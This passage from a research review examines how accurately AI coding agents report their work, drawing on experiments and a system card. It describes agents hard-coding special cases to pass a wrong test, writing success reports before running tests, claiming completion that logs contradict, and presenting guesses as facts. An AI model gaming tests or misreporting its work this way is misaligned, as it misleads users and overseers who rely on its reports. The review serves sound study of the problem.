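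The true rate of hidden failures for this model and these tasks is probably below about 8%, since none occurred in 36 runs. In some runs the agent explained its edit to the contradictory test poorly, calling it a typo fix, but it did tell the user about the edit. A check of only the agent's actions would have counted nine of these runs as false reports of success.

Ghosh then tested three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected value. In 55 runs, a model passed the tests by adding a special case. For example, a version of `sum_even` could return a fixed number whenever the list is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. An agent that did this could truthfully report that every test passes and still badly mislead its user.

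After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report covering its changes, its reasons and anything the user should know. All 55 reports mentioned the special case. Before the request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 runs. They had mostly written nothing to the user, so this was more an omission than a false claim, but a user who saw only the passing tests would still have been misled.

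A language model that read only the final reports identified all 55 special cases, while fixed rules applied to the logs and files identified 27. The request for the reports invited the models to mention problems, so reports written without that invitation might leave more out.

In another 40 runs, Sonnet had to write a report file along with its code. In five of them, its first command wrote both the program and a report that the tests had passed, before it ran any tests. The tests then failed, and the model corrected all five reports before it finished. Ghosh found no false claims of success in the final versions. The early versions appear only in the log of the agent's commands, which Ghosh stored where the agent couldn't edit it.

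Agents' admissions of failure were also accurate in a study of much larger tasks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers, or improve existing agents. They then compared 61 final reports with the files, the commands and the feedback that the coding agents had received during the work.

| What the final report stated | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
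|---|---|---|
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

Of the 61 reports, nine were contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. If the contradictions were distributed at random among the reports, this would happen less than 2% of the time. An admission of failure is therefore some evidence that a report is accurate. This may be partly because an agent that admits failure makes fewer claims that the records could contradict.

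The 9 in 40 is not comparable with the 37.24% found in SWE-chat, because Wang and colleagues counted only claims that the records contradicted, not ones that merely went beyond what the records supported. They also didn't count a report as false just because the finished agent later failed hidden tests.

Six of the nine reports came from tasks that required a new agent. In four of those six, the coding agent said its code worked without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the right files for both sample cases, but the program differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 made a worse error by calling its agent complete and validated one round after receiving feedback with scores of 5 out of 100 on both sample cases.

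In Parikh's small trial, most of the agents never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, which is consistent with the admissions in these studies.

### Correct test results and a misread task

A coding agent can report its own test results accurately even when its work is mostly wrong. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) asked four coding agents to make a series of changes to small web services, with and without a page of coding rules. In the 504 steps of the main experiment, the agents claimed 209 times that they had finished. In 11 of those cases, the program passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri calls these cases over-claims based only on the hidden tests, so the agents may still have reported their own test results accurately.

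All 11 came from one agent, Codex running on GPT-6.1 Sol, and only when it had the page of rules. One rule required certain requests, such as payments, to carry a key so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Two other rules were to do exactly what the task asked and to read anything ambiguous in the strictest way. Codex required the key in parts of the service where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests never supplied a key, so most of them failed.

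Codex correctly reported that all 17 of its own tests passed. In the same message, it stated that the service now required the key, so a user who knew the task well could have spotted the mistake. A check against the log could easily have missed it, because the log would have confirmed that the tests passed.

The 11 cases came from four projects in which later steps built on the first, so they are closer to four mistakes than eleven. The other three agents read the same rules without making this error. There was also no sign that the agents invented test runs. Dhuri could analyse the commands of Claude Code and Codex, and in all 288 of their steps the agent had run the tests before its final message.

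Ma and colleagues' agents similarly earned near-perfect test scores while parts of the library they had been asked to build were missing or unused. To find the problem in either experiment, someone had to compare the work with the request.

### Figures from a developer

AI companies measure false reports by their own models. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

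The fall from 65.2% to 4.6% suggests that developers can greatly reduce how often models write dishonest summaries. The 4.6% is not comparable with the 37.24% of SWE-chat reports that contained an unfaithful claim. The older model's 65.2% rate suggests that the situations were chosen to make a dishonest summary likely, and "dishonest" is narrower than "unfaithful", which includes good-faith errors. The figures also predate the Claude 5.5 models that Ghosh tested.

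The same system card describes problems in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 886 real internal sessions and found six recurring kinds of failure. In some, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort or presented guesses as facts. These resemble the problems that users found in SWE-chat, and Mythos 5 was among the strongest models available at the time. The number of sessions examined does not indicate how often the failures occurred.

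### Why agents overstate their results

A common explanation for inaccurate reports is that training rewards models for confidently reporting that they finished. Yang and colleagues take this idea from Tang and colleagues, whose labels of inaccurate reports in SWE-chat they used as a starting point. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes tests, but measuring whether its report is accurate is harder. If the people or models that score the work give higher scores to confident reports, training could teach a model to write one whatever the result.

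Nobody has tested this explanation on coding agents' reports. The closest evidence that Yang and colleagues cite comes from other systems. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a software tool would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. This shows that training against a judge can produce the behaviour, but the effect depends on the judge. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

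*Why do models task game* raises the question of why a model falsely claims that a task is complete. The model may be following a crude rule of thumb, or it may be trying to do what the user wants and getting that wrong. The cases from SWE-chat fit both explanations. When an agent claims that a plugin works because a test passed, it may really have drawn that conclusion, but we can't tell from a log.

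The evidence is better for some of the immediate causes. One is that agents describe their work without checking its final state, as in four of the contradicted reports in AgentSWE and Sonnet's five early reports in Ghosh's experiment. Those reports described the result the agent expected, much as a model's explanation of its program can describe the plan instead of the code. An agent could avoid many such errors by rerunning the tests after its last edit and before writing the report.

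Another likely cause is that the agent judges its work in the same conversation where it produced that work. In an experiment by Khullar and colleagues, this led GPT-5 to overrate its faulty fixes. The experiment is stronger evidence than the case studies, but its models gave ratings instead of writing reports, so the size of the effect on reports is unknown.

Instructions also affect how accurately models report results. When Ghost told the small model to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it reported the task as done in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem each time. Half of the runs without the instruction also put the model under more pressure to finish, but two of the four reports came from runs without that pressure. Together with the 55 special cases that the Claude models disclosed on request, this suggests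 that some reports are misleading because nobody asked the model to disclose problems.

An obstacle in the task may also prompt a false report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests this with 200 tasks in which something the agent needs, such as a download tool, doesn't work. The agent can report the problem, or it can invent the missing file and report success. Ghosh's small model faced an obstacle in every run and never hid it, so an obstacle alone doesn't make every model report falsely.

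Researchers could test whether training causes inaccurate reports by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. Both would earn the same reward for working code, but one would also lose reward for each claim that its log didn't support. If that copy wrote more accurate reports and solved as many tasks, rewarding only working code would be a likely cause of the inaccuracy. The researchers would also have to penalise vague reports, because an agent can avoid false claims by leaving out what it achieved.
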